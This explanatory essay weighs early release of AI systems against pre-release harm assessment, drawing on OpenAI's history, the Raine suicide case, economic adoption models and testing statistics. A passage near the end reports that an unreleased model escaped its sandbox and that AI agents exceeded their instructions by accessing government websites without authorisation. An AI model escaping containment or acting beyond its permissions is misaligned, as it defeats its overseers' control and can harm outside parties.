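# When Low Stakes Justify Learning from the Deployment of AI Systems, and When Harms Must Be Assessed First

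## What are the two approaches, and how did the dispute arise?

A company that builds an artificial intelligence (AI) system can test it for harms before release, or it can release the system, watch what happens and fix what goes wrong. Most developers do both, and the dispute is over how much they may leave for users to discover. Supporters of early release argue that today's systems can do only limited damage, and that developers will need the lessons by the time more dangerous systems arrive. Critics answer that a system that does little damage on average can still kill someone, and that developers should assess such harms before exposing anyone to them.

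Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, argued for early release on 11 April 2025 in a conversation with Chris Anderson, the head of TED, at the TED2025 conference. TED published the conversation as *OpenAI's Sam Altman talks ChatGPT, AI agents and superintelligence*. Anderson asked why members of OpenAI's safety team had left, and Altman pointed to the company's track record. Anderson thought the track record was irrelevant because the technology's power was growing exponentially, and that what mattered was whether OpenAI could shut things down quickly if it saw a danger. Altman agreed that the stakes would rise, but said the way to learn to build safe systems was "this iterative process of deploying them to the world" and getting "feedback while the stakes are relatively low", according to the transcript in The Singju Post.

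Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, took his own life the same day. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that he had discussed suicide with ChatGPT for months (Insurance Journal, *OpenAI, Altman Sued Over ChatGPT's Role in Teen's Suicide*, 2025). On 16 September his father, Matthew Raine, testified before a US Senate subcommittee, as did other bereaved parents (Fortune, 2025). In *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots*, Raine (2025) quoted Altman's sentence, pointed out the date, and asked the senators and Altman, "low stakes for who?"

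The shared date has no bearing on the argument. Altman was also talking about different risks. Earlier in the conversation he had listed what he called big risks: people using AI for bioterrorism, AI that poses a serious cybersecurity challenge, and systems that improve themselves until nobody controls them. He then mentioned "a lot of other stuff", by which he meant disinformation, or models saying things that people don't like. A chatbot that spends months talking with a suicidal boy fits neither group well. By "relatively", Altman compared present systems with future ones, while Raine wasn't comparing his son's death with a future catastrophe. Each man could be right by his own measure, so the word "stakes" needs to be used more carefully than it usually is.

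### The basic terms

Stakes are how much people can lose through a release. A claim about stakes must specify who loses, over what time, and whether anyone can undo the loss. Altman's sentence makes most sense as a claim about society's losses over the years before much more capable systems arrive, with time to recover from mistakes. Raine's question was about one person's loss, which nobody could undo. That loss was a severe harm, meaning death, serious injury, or another loss to a person that later correction or payment cannot make up for.

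Iterative deployment is the practice of releasing successive versions of a system to real users and correcting each version based on what its use reveals. A company might follow this practice merely because its competitors do. The stake-based approach is the moral view that learning from deployment is acceptable as long as the deployment can do little harm.

The precautionary approach requires a developer who sees a credible risk of severe harm to assess and reduce it before exposing people to it, even if the evidence is incomplete. This prior risk assessment involves identifying, estimating and reducing a system's possible harms before release, with the option of not releasing it. A company that has already decided to launch can still learn from an assessment, but the assessment can no longer stop the launch.

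Two more terms help to compare the approaches. Correction time is the time between a harm's first occurrence and the developer changing the system so that the harm stops. The stake-based approach depends on keeping this time short, but even a quick correction comes too late for the user whose case revealed the fault. A user-week is one person using a system for one week. Altman told the TED audience that ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users, which amounts to about 500 million user-weeks every week. At that size, a hypothetical harm that occurred once in 100 million user-weeks would affect about five people a week. Each user's risk would be tiny, but at least one user would almost certainly be harmed every week.

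### From GPT-2 to iterative deployment

OpenAI began more cautiously. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a program that had learned to write by predicting the next word in text from eight million web pages. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the company said that it would withhold the full model "due to our concerns about malicious applications", and it released a much smaller one. It feared that people would use GPT-2 to produce misleading news, impersonate others online, and automate abuse, spam and phishing. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and admitted that it was not sure it was right. It knew that other researchers could build the same thing, but expected that withholding the model would limit how many did so at first and give the field time to discuss the consequences.

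Many academic researchers thought OpenAI had exaggerated the danger, and some suspected a publicity stunt. In the online magazine The Gradient, *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019) urged full publication, while *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* (2019) defended the company, arguing that AI research could not be sustainable unless researchers considered how people might misuse what they released.

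In May 2019 OpenAI switched to what it called staged release, publishing increasingly large versions over time so that people could study the effects of each. More generally, staged release means widening access in steps, each depending on evidence from the one before. According to MIT Technology Review, the February model was about 8 per cent of the full size and the May model about a quarter. OpenAI gave selected partners early access to the bigger versions for research. By August, according to *How to Share Dangerous AI* (2019), OpenAI had found no malicious use and knew of five other groups that had replicated the complete model. It expected staged release to become "a key foundation of responsible publication of AI".

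OpenAI released the full model in November, and its stated reasons show how evidence from one stage can inform the next. Researchers at Cornell University had asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's writing out of ten. The medium-sized version scored 6.07, the next size up 6.72 and the full model 6.91. The small size of the last increase made OpenAI more inclined to release the full model. However, a team at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda, and OpenAI's own detector caught only about 95 per cent of the full model's text, which the company thought too low to rely on alone. OpenAI said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but added that it could not be aware of every threat and that misuse would become more likely as such programs wrote more reliably.

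OpenAI released its next big model, GPT-3, differently. From June 2020, outside developers could build on it through an interface, while OpenAI kept the model itself. A company can alter or withdraw a model that it runs itself, but it cannot recall one that others have downloaded. Learning from use became much more practical once the company running the model could act on what it learned. In 2022, OpenAI wrote that deployment had taught it far more about safety and misuse than research alone could have.

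In February 2023 OpenAI stated the low-stakes argument in full in *Planning for AGI and Beyond*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, was its term for systems generally smarter than humans. The company argued that releasing weaker systems first would reduce the number of situations in which humanity had only one chance to get things right, and would let people work out what they wanted from AI "while the stakes are relatively low". Altman used the same words at TED two years later, but to argue that developers could use this period to learn how to make their products safe, rather than that society could use it to adapt and regulate. His later argument is harder to defend to someone like Raine, because users bear the risk while the developer learns.

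In *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in March 2025, OpenAI said that it used to expect AGI to arrive in a sudden jump. On that view, developers could do little beforehand except practise by treating weak systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power", which OpenAI said was how it had treated GPT-2. It now expected gradual progress, in which developers learn from each system how to make the next one safe.

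Miles Brundage, who co-wrote the original GPT-2 announcement and later became OpenAI's head of policy research, immediately objected. In a reply reported in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025), he wrote that none of the caution over GPT-2 was based on expecting a sudden jump. He said OpenAI had released the model in increments and shared lessons at each step, which was "100% consistent" with iterative deployment.

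The 2019 announcement mostly supports Brundage's account. In it, OpenAI worried about spam and fake news and did not mention a leap to AGI. The announcement also gives some support to OpenAI's later account, since OpenAI hoped to set an example for more powerful future models. Altman has since moved closer to Brundage on the history, though not on its lesson. In April 2026, Altman (2026) called the fear of releasing GPT-2 "a misplaced worry" in *Our principles* and, in the same sentence, credited it with leading OpenAI to iterative deployment.

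Nobody found the flood of fake text that OpenAI had feared from GPT-2, which is some evidence that the worry was misplaced. But it is weak evidence about whether caution was reasonable in February 2019, when nobody had yet looked. It is even weaker evidence about other systems, because GPT-2 wrote too unreliably to be of much use to anyone, including criminals. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, makes a related point in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* (2025). He argues that people who conclude that OpenAI looked silly, without understanding exactly why the decision was a mistake, will learn the wrong lesson from it.

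### Where the approaches overlap

Hardly anyone holds either view in a pure form. When Anderson asked whether OpenAI checked for the big risks internally, Altman said "of course" and cited its Preparedness Framework, the company's written procedure for doing so. In *Planning for AGI and Beyond*, OpenAI endorsed independent audits before new releases and promised to change its plans significantly if the balance of benefits and dangers shifted. In 2025 the company said it assessed models before and after deployment and might limit a risky one to trusted users.

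OpenAI has since gone further for the most capable systems. On 30 November 2026, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman argued in *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that under the proposal, developers would need safeguards in place before each step up in capability. This is compatible with what Altman said at TED, because if low stakes are the reason for releasing first and learning afterwards, high stakes are a reason to learn before releasing.

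Raine asked for something stricter than most advocates of precaution do. He told the senators that OpenAI must guarantee ChatGPT's safety or withdraw GPT-4o, the model his son Adam had used. No amount of testing could support a literal guarantee, and the precautionary approach as defined above doesn't demand one. Raine also wanted safety work to continue after release. He complained that OpenAI's systems had flagged Adam's messages but nobody had told the family. In *Questions for the Record*, his written answers to senators that October, Raine (2025) asked Congress to mandate safety testing. He also wanted conversations between minors and ChatGPT about self-harm to stop altogether, which a company can enforce only by monitoring how people use its product.

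### What still divides them

The two approaches agree on much but disagree on three questions, the most obvious being what counts as low stakes. A developer who compares a chatbot with a future superintelligence will call almost any present harm small, but a parent who asks whether a child could die because of the chatbot will not. Averages don't resolve this disagreement, because the two may agree on every number and still disagree about which loss should determine whether the stakes are low.

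They also disagree about who may be exposed to the risk. OpenAI first gave GPT-2's larger versions to partners who had agreed to study them. It released ChatGPT to the public, and Adam's parents thought it was a homework helper. Raine wrote that they would never have let him use it if there had been any warning. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI's dangers, told Nolan that OpenAI's approach amounted to "reckless experimenting on the public". That criticism would be weaker if the people at risk had known about the risk and accepted it, or if OpenAI had kept those least able to judge it out of the early stages.

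The remaining question is who must show what before release. Brundage's main complaint about the 2025 post was that it seemed to require "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers" from anyone who wanted to slow down, and otherwise to let OpenAI "just keep shipping". Altman's *Our principles* puts the burden on the company, at least on paper, by saying that OpenAI should err on the side of caution when it is uncertain and relax its constraints as evidence comes in. The difference is largest when nobody has any evidence yet. Suppose no one knows whether months of conversation with a chatbot can push a vulnerable teenager towards suicide. Altman's 2026 rule would require the company to find out before it lets teenagers have those conversations, whereas the rule Brundage feared would let it carry on until somebody else showed that they cause this harm.

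## Why release an AI system before its harms are known?

Supporters of early release seldom set out the whole case in one place. OpenAI and Altman have given parts of it in posts and talks over several years, and together the parts make an argument with five premises:

1. Some of an AI system's harms appear only when people use it.
2. The harms that present systems do are small, and developers can correct them.
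3. Later systems will be able to do much more damage.
4. What developers learn from present systems will help them make later ones safe.
5. Society needs time to adapt to AI, and it adapts by living with real systems.

If all five are true, a developer that withholds a system until it knows the harms will make the same mistakes later, with a more dangerous system and among people who have had no practice in dealing with one.

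### What the premises depend on

In *Planning for AGI and Beyond*, OpenAI wrote that most expert predictions about AI had been wrong so far, which made "planning in a vacuum very difficult". That is a good reason to expect surprises when people use a system, but they justify releasing it only if safer methods, such as laboratory tests or a trial with paid volunteers, would have missed them. The developer also has to monitor for them. If a company releases a chatbot without any way of noticing that a user is in danger, it exposes its users to that danger without learning about it.

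The case for early release depends not only on whose losses count but also on how quickly developers can correct harms. The hypothetical harm that befalls about five ChatGPT users a week would affect about ten people if the developer took two weeks to notice and stop it, and about 260 if it took a year. In Stanford eCorner's *Is Developing AI Worth the Money?* (2024), a recording of a talk to students, Altman admitted that OpenAI ships "imperfect products" but said that it has "a very tight feedback loop". That is plausible for faults that users see at once and complain about, such as code that doesn't run. But a lonely user who is slowly coming to depend on a chatbot may never complain, and may even rate it highly.

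Hardly anyone in this dispute doubts that later systems will be more dangerous. But the argument for early release also requires the danger to rise slowly and visibly enough for developers to notice that the period of low stakes is ending. If they notice one release late, a rule that lets them learn from deployment while the stakes are low will have allowed a release it should have stopped.

The point about society would favour release even if laboratory tests could find every fault. Altman told the students that OpenAI would be a bad neighbour if it built AGI in a basement without the world knowing. "AI and surprise don't go well together", he said, and people want a gradual rollout that they can influence. In April 2026 he wrote that society needs time to contend with each new level of capability and work out what to do about it. So the gaps between releases must be long enough for schools,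 courts and legislatures to respond.

Releases may also shorten those gaps. Mowshowitz argues that ChatGPT mattered mainly because it set off a rush of use, interest and spending on AI and brought OpenAI capital and attention. If he is right, the release that introduced the public to modern AI also made the more dangerous systems arrive sooner.

Even if all five premises hold, they justify only as much exposure as learning and adaptation require. Once a developer has learned what it can from a version, it needs another reason to keep that version on sale. The usefulness of these products to millions of people may be a good one. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI's practice is "primarily a business case", and an extremely compelling one. He agrees that safety also favours it for now, but considers that "essentially a coincidence".

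### Whether the lessons carry over

The fourth premise is the most disputed. OpenAI defended it in *How we think about safety and alignment*. The company used to expect a "discontinuous" world, in which AI systems solve toy problems until one of them transforms everything. It now expects a "continuous" world, in which the first AGI is one point along a series of increasingly useful systems, so lessons from one apply to the next. OpenAI concluded that in the continuous world "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". It compared the release of ChatGPT to a Rorschach test, because observers saw a setback for safety or a chance to learn depending on whether they expected a sudden jump or gradual progress.

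Mowshowitz accepts much of this. He doesn't expect AI to go overnight from being nearly useless to improving itself, and he supports releasing models at present, with proper precautions. But he argues that steady growth in usefulness can still bring abrupt changes in what keeps people safe, which he calls phase changes. Between one model and the next, existing precautions may stop working or no longer match the threat. He lists five OpenAI releases that felt like jumps at the time, from GPT-3 to the research tool Deep Research, and he expects the most important jumps to come later. The worst would be one in which safety methods fail just as the model becomes capable enough to make their failure dangerous. He thinks the two are quite likely to coincide, because greater capability is one of the main things that could cause the failure.

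In that case a long run of successful releases would have made developers confident in methods that were about to fail. OpenAI's practice of stacking several safeguards might not help much either. Mowshowitz argues that a model that can get around one safeguard would mostly be able to get around the others, so several layers may offer little more protection than one extra chance to stop it.

None of the five jumps on his list led to anything terrible, which counts somewhat in OpenAI's favour. But developers' methods worked well enough each time, so we can't learn from those releases what happens when the methods fail. OpenAI also claims less in its post than its slogan about deployment suggests, warning that insights from earlier models or different training methods are "useful but not definitive" for future ones. Learning from use is therefore worthwhile, but a good record with one model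 can't replace an assessment of the next.

Mowshowitz concludes that releasing successive versions makes sense only if developers use the releases partly "to figure out when to stop". He would allow a company to be bolder with a model that it runs itself than with one that others can download. He thinks it would be strange to deploy a model despite serious uncertainty about its safety, especially if nobody could undo the deployment.

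### The older case for trial and error

*An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (Van de Poel, 2015) starts from David Collingridge's control dilemma. While a technology is new, people can change it easily, but they don't yet know what it will do to society. By the time they know, it may be so entrenched that they can hardly change it.

One alternative is to get better at anticipating effects. Van de Poel thinks this is worthwhile but limited, because surprises will still happen and because people who imagine the future are drawn to thrilling, unlikely scenarios. His example is "grey goo", the idea that tiny self-copying robots might consume all the matter on the planet. Eric Drexler, who came up with the idea, later conceded that it was unlikely and that other concerns about nanotechnology deserved more attention. Similarly, an AI company may be right to prepare for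 bioterrorism and runaway superintelligence, but could still overlook the harm that months of conversation with its chatbot can do to an unhappy teenager.

The other way out is to introduce a technology gradually, monitor its effects and adjust it as needed. Van de Poel traces this idea to several thinkers. The philosopher Karl Popper argued for "piecemeal social engineering", in which reformers try changes in a limited part of society and learn from their errors instead of remaking everything at once. Charles Lindblom, a political scientist and economist, thought that people can't gather or process enough information to plan comprehensively, so the best they can often do is "muddle through" in small steps. Collingridge himself came to favour trial and error, and blamed several expensive technical failures on the lack of it. Aaron Wildavsky argued that efforts to anticipate and prevent particular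 risks often weaken a society's resilience, by which he meant its ability to cope with dangers that nobody foresaw.

These are strong arguments for learning from experience, and Altman now uses some of the same vocabulary. In his April 2026 essay, he calls resilience an expansion of iterative deployment. His examples are countermeasures that would work against any new pathogen and using AI to secure software before attackers find its weaknesses.

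But Popper wanted experiments in a limited part of society, and Lindblom wanted small steps. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within about two months of its launch. OpenAI's releases have often been small steps in capability but have reached enormous numbers of people, and this tradition supports only the small steps in capability. Fast growth also brings forward the second half of Collingridge's dilemma, when a technology becomes hard to change, because people build their work and habits around a product before anyone has studied its effects. Wildavsky's argument is limited too, because a society's recovery from a surprise doesn't help the people the surprise killed.

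### Learning by waiting and learning by use

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models how quickly a new technology should spread when people can learn both by waiting and by using it. In the model, an economy has many sectors, and each can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which the paper calls a disaster. If that happens, some of the sectors that have switched will be unable to switch back.

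Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming, but each year without one slightly lowers the probability that it is. Let μ be this probability, and λ the yearly rate at which a disaster would arrive if one were coming. While nothing happens, μ falls at the rate λμ(1 − μ). In the economists' numerical example, μ starts at 20 per cent and λ is 0.05, so a disaster that was coming would take 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 years without a disaster, μ is about 8 per cent, and after 40 it is about 3 per cent.

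A sector should switch to the new technology once the extra output outweighs the expected loss from a disaster, which is the chance of a disaster arriving, multiplied by the chance of getting stuck with the technology, multiplied by everything the sector would then lose. As μ falls, more sectors pass this test. In the example, half of the sectors that switch get stuck, and the damage is between one and five times a sector's output. If the old technology improves by 2 per cent a year, the best path to full adoption takes about 40 years when the new one improves by 2.6 per cent a year, and almost 60 years when it improves by 3.8 per cent.

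Acemoglu and Lensman give two reasons why a more promising technology should spread more slowly. The damage a technology can do grows with its capabilities, and when growth is fast, most of the benefit lies far in the future, so a short delay gives up little of it. They chose many of the numbers for illustration, so the direction of the result matters more than the exact figures. OpenAI treats the growing danger of AI as a reason to release systems now, while in this model it is a reason to hold back.

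The two sides draw opposite conclusions from the same premise because they disagree about where knowledge comes from. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns at the same speed regardless of how many sectors have adopted the technology. They defend this as a simplification because people can recognise many misuses of a technology before it is widespread. In their conclusion, they concede that early adoption might help society learn, which could justify experiments in a few sectors.

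Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes instead that harms are discovered through use. He calls this learning by doing, and the earlier version "lab learning". In his model, a regulator chooses how widely to adopt AI in the first of two periods. If AI is harmful, the chance of seeing a warning sign equals the share of the economy that has adopted it, so 30 per cent adoption gives a 30 per cent chance. If the regulator can reverse its decision, it should sometimes adopt AI in full even though it expects a loss in the first period, because of what it will learn for the second.

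The result changes if adoption is irreversible. A regulator who is optimistic about AI should then slow down to avoid being stuck with a harmful technology. A pessimistic regulator, who would otherwise have refused AI altogether, may allow some use to learn whether the technology is harmful.

According to Gans, laboratories work well for testing drugs, building materials and other products that behave in much the same way outside the laboratory as in it, but badly when people change their behaviour in response to a product. A new social media algorithm, for instance, may look innocuous at first and have broader effects once it is in general use. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of Gans's paper, infers that a pause makes sense only if people can learn about the harms during it. That is a fair demand to make of anyone who wants a pause,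 but a pause can also give a developer time to build safeguards against harms it already suspects.

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for both kinds of learning, and for side effects that take time to become visible. They consider a firm that gains more than society does if a technology succeeds, or loses less if it fails, and that may know more than its regulator. They prove that the best protection against the worst case is a cap on how far the firm may scale up in each period, which the regulator adjusts as evidence arrives. The cap restrains a firm that would otherwise go too fast. If the firm goes more slowly than the cap allows, it does so to keep the option of stopping, which also benefits society. The regulator therefore doesn't need to find out everything the firm knows.

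Such a cap amounts to staged release with a regulator in charge. It is the most convincing of the three answers because some of AI's harms do come to light in each way. The two economists don't say where the cap should be or who should enforce it. They also think that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments now looks premature, because more powerful systems "have not caused significant harm". That can only be a judgement about society's total losses, and families like the Raines would not accept it as a description of their own.

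### A two-period example

Whether to release a system before its harms are known depends heavily on where knowledge of those harms comes from. Suppose a system brings benefits worth 10 in each of two periods if everyone uses it. It also has a 20 per cent chance of doing harm worth 100 per period. If the developer finds the harm in the first period, it withdraws the system before the second.

Releasing the system to everyone gives an expected result of 10 − 20 = −10 in the first period. By the end of that period, the developer knows whether the system is safe. There is an 80 per cent chance that it is and brings 10 in the second period, which adds an expected 8. The total is −2. The other choices work out as follows.

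| What the developer does first | First period | Second period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releases to everyone | −10 | 8 | −2 |
| Runs a pilot with 5% of users, which reveals any harm | −0.5 | 8 | 7.5 |
| Waits, and laboratory tests reveal any harm | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Waits, but laboratory tests cannot reveal the harm | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, the developer learns nothing by waiting. Release still looks like a loss of 10, so the developer never releases the system.

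If laboratory testing can find the harm, waiting is best, because a pilot would expose people unnecessarily. Otherwise, the pilot is worth 7.5 and waiting is worth zero. The stake-based argument is strongest in this second case, because a developer who refuses to expose anyone gives up a system that was probably safe and useful. By the same calculation, however, releasing the system to everyone is worse than not releasing it at all.

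Releasing to everyone looks better when harm is less likely, and it breaks even when the chance of harm is about 18 per cent. At 15 per cent, it is worth 3.5 overall despite an expected loss of 5 in the first period, which illustrates Gans's point about accepting a loss in order to learn. But a reliable pilot is worth 8.25 at the same chance of harm. Exposing everyone for the sake of learning makes sense only if exposing fewer people wouldn't provide the same information.

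The figure of 7.5 assumes that the pilot is certain to reveal the harm. On Gans's assumption, a pilot with 5 per cent of users would have only a 5 per cent chance of revealing it. If the pilot found nothing, the chance of harm would fall from 20 per cent to about 19, which is still too high for a full release. The developer would have spent 0.5 and learned almost nothing. The pilot would need about a 58 per cent chance of revealing the harm to be worth running.

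Which assumption is more accurate depends on the harm. A pilot with five per cent of ChatGPT's 500 million users would include 25 million people. A harm that occurs once per million user-weeks would affect about 25 of them in the first week. One that occurs once per 100 million user-weeks would affect about three of them in twelve weeks, and the developer might well fail to recognise those cases. Mass unemployment or widespread disinformation might not appear in a pilot at all, because they arise only when a large part of society uses the technology. Gans's assumption fits these harms better than it fits injuries to individual users.

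The value of releasing a system early also depends on whether the release can be reversed. If nobody could withdraw the system from users who already had it, a full release would be worth −20, because a harmful system would keep doing damage in the second period. The pilot would still be worth 6.6, because only a twentieth of the users would still have it.

The developer may value these options differently from society. Suppose it collects all of the benefit but bears only 30% of the harm. A full release is then worth 12 to the developer and a pilot only 8.2, so it would choose the full release, the only option in the table that leaves society worse off. Acemoglu and Lensman reach the same conclusion about firms in general, so they propose taxes on early use, or a rule that delays the technology in the sectors where it could do the most damage.

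All these sums add gains and losses across different people. The benefit of 10 might be millions of people each saving a little time, and the harm of 100 might be several deaths. Readers can't tell from a total of 7.5 who gained and who died. Someone who thinks that small conveniences can't make up for a death will reject the method, whatever the total.

### When OpenAI says it would hold back

OpenAI has never presented early release as right in all circumstances. Altman told the Stanford students that future developments could make iterative deployment a worse strategy. The company's 2025 post described what it might do if a model's risks became unacceptable even relative to its benefits. OpenAI would probably test such a model in secure, controlled settings. It might then deploy the model only in constrained environments or to trusted users, or release things the AI had developed instead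 of the AI itself. For example, a company could publish a model's vaccine design without releasing the model. These options let a developer keep learning while exposing far fewer people, much as the pilot does in the example.

Altman's April 2026 promise to err on the side of caution covers more kinds of harm. In the same passage, he lists "minimizing local harms" as a duty alongside preventing catastrophes, so the promise can naturally be read to include harm to a single user. He also wrote that there may be periods when OpenAI must work with governments and other developers to solve serious safety problems before going further.

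Events that began before any release soon tested these statements. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and early evidence that an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that OpenAI had paused its most advanced training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it.

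In September OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by accessing government websites without authorisation. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the company again paused training of its most advanced models and, a week later, delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, but OpenAI's head of safety systems said it "didn't quite meet the bar", because the company also had to guard against unauthorised behaviour.

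OpenAI did hold back, by its own account "at a real competitive cost". The episode also complicates the debate about release, because a model that can break out of its test environment can affect outsiders while its developer is still assessing it. Both approaches treat release as the moment when people become exposed.

In November, Altman and Brockman proposed limits on superintelligence that would make this kind of restraint a shared rule, so that a cautious developer doesn't fall behind its rivals. Constantin reports that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. The proposed measure is perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, and the first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. OpenAI didn't say where that threshold should be, who would check that developers kept to it, or what would happen if one didn't.

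Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on online learning, called the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is fair to the extent that nobody could enforce the proposal as it stands. But the link to monitoring gives it some content, since developers can test whether they can follow what a model is doing and may find that they can't. The larger problem is that a perplexity score doesn't measure how a chatbot will respond to a suicidal teenager, and a model far below any threshold for superintelligence could still respond disastrously. For such models, the November proposal adds nothing to Altman's promise in April, and the company decides how much evidence is enough to relax its caution.

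## How much can testing before release find?

The case for early release starts from the premise that some harms appear only when people use a system. This is true of harms that strike a tiny fraction of users at random, because no developer can recruit enough testers to expect even one case. But many harms are rare because few users are ever in the situation that causes them. A tester can create that situation deliberately, so what a developer finds before release depends heavily on what it thinks to look for.

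### What a clean record proves

Suppose that every trial of a system has the same chance p of causing a certain harm, and that the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no harm in n trials is then (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians reject values of p that would make this chance less than 5 per cent, so the highest value they don't reject satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. The 95 per cent upper bound on the rate of a harm that never occurred in n independent trials is therefore about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three.

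Eypasch (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who were reporting new keyhole operations with no deaths. In the published series he examined, no patient had lost a limb or died because the surgeon injured a major blood vessel, but the true rate could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100, depending on the series. The rule gives only an upper limit, and the true rate may be far lower.

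If a chatbot causes a harm once in 10 million user-weeks, a developer would need 30 million user-weeks of testing to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one case. With 30,000 testers, that would take 1,000 weeks, or about 19 years. A product with 100 million weekly users would reach that total in about two days, and the developer should expect three cases in that time.

A harm that takes six months of conversation to develop would not appear in those two days, however many people were using the product. A developer would have to wait six months to see it in either a test or a release, so a release loses much of its advantage in speed.

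The classic example of this arithmetic is *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report in which Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they were as safe as human drivers. The American road death rate is 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, the cars would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that their rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the cars' death rate to within 20 per cent would require 96 deaths, which at the human rate means about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet.

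The taxi company Waymo says its cars had driven 170.7 million miles without a human driver by the end of 2025, and Fortune reported more than 270 million by June 2026. Waymo needed a service already open to the public to cover that distance.

Kalra and Paddock called for new ways of demonstrating safety and for regulations that can change as the technology does, not for companies to simply release the cars and see what happens. Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, quotes Lorenzo Strigini, who defends their calculation and notes two conditions on it: the car and the way people use it must stay the same, and the distance driven must be the only evidence of safety. A company that updates its chatbot every few weeks breaks the first condition. The second condition matters more for testing, because developers can gather other evidence.

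### From a case to a cause

A developer who sees a case of harm may not know whether the product caused it. Suicide, for example, kills roughly one person in 10,000 worldwide each year. Among 100 million users, about 55 would die by suicide in any two days even without the chatbot. That number would often vary by seven or more through chance alone, so nobody could detect three extra deaths by counting.

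Over a year, the harm would add about 520 deaths to the 10,000 expected without it. That increase is well beyond chance variation, but the developer may never learn that a user has died. It would also have to know how many users would have died anyway, and overestimating that number by 5 per cent would hide the effect.

Drug companies face the same problem. *Aspects to consider in causality assessment of safety signals* (Hammad, Afsar and colleagues, 2023) advises them to compare the observed number of cases with the expected number, and to examine individual cases for timing and other explanations. Some of the strongest evidence comes from a patient whose symptoms stop when the drug is withdrawn and return when the patient takes it again. This test is impossible after a death, and it would be wrong to put someone through a second crisis to run it. A developer can give its model the same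 conversation again, but this shows only whether the model would give the same reply, not whether the reply caused the harm.

Hammad and colleagues also warn against mistaking a step in the causal chain for a rival explanation. If a drug raises blood pressure, a patient's high blood pressure doesn't rule out the drug as a cause of their heart attack. If a chatbot has discouraged a user from confiding in family, the user's isolation also doesn't rule out the chatbot as a cause of harm. An AI company has one advantage over a drug company because it may hold a complete record of what its product told the user, though it still has to find that record among hundreds of millions.

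### Testing for behaviour

Testers don't have to wait for a death if they can measure the behaviour that leads to one. Kalra and Paddock found that a few million miles of driving could be enough to demonstrate that self-driving cars have acceptably low rates of injuries and crashes, because these are much more common than deaths. For chatbots, the difference in frequency between unsafe behaviour and deaths is probably larger. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 gave unsafe assistance involving self-harm in 3.7 of every 100,000 replies in a sample of real ChatGPT conversations. By the rule of three, a tester would need about 81,000 replies for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one unsafe reply of this kind, and a computer can generate that many without exposing any users to them.

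Testers can further improve their chances of finding rare harms by concentrating on dangerous situations. Suppose that the harm that occurs once in 10 million user-weeks affects only people in a suicidal crisis, and that one user-week in 10,000 involves such a crisis. The harm then occurs once in every 1,000 of those crisis weeks. A developer that realistically simulated 3,000 of them would have a 95 per cent chance of seeing the failure at least once. With ordinary testers, it would need 30 million user-weeks to have the same chance.

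The developer can run such a simulation by having a second AI model play the user. The model might follow a profile written by clinicians, perhaps of a teenager who starts by asking for homework help and mentions self-harm only after weeks of conversation. The developer can then vary the teenager's age, wording and history, and see whether the chatbot's replies get worse as the conversation gets longer. The simulated teenager's reactions come from the profile and the second model, and may not match a real teenager's, so the test can show what the chatbot says to someone in danger but not how its replies affect a real person.

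A developer could use a controlled trial to test whether a chatbot affects loneliness, sleep or dependence, by randomly assigning adult volunteers to use it or not and comparing the groups afterwards. By a common rule of thumb, a trial needs about 16/d² people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations. Detecting a tenth of a standard deviation would therefore take about 1,600 people per group. Over 12 weeks, the chatbot group would contribute 19,200 user-weeks. If no severe harms occurred, that would rule out only those more common than about 1 in 6,400 user-weeks. The trial could therefore show that a chatbot makes people lonelier, but would provide almost no direct evidence about very rare deaths. It would probably also exclude people in crisis, for their own protection.

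Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) report in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* that less than 6 per cent of evaluations of generative AI by December 2023 took account of how people and systems interact. They also found too few studies that followed users over time.

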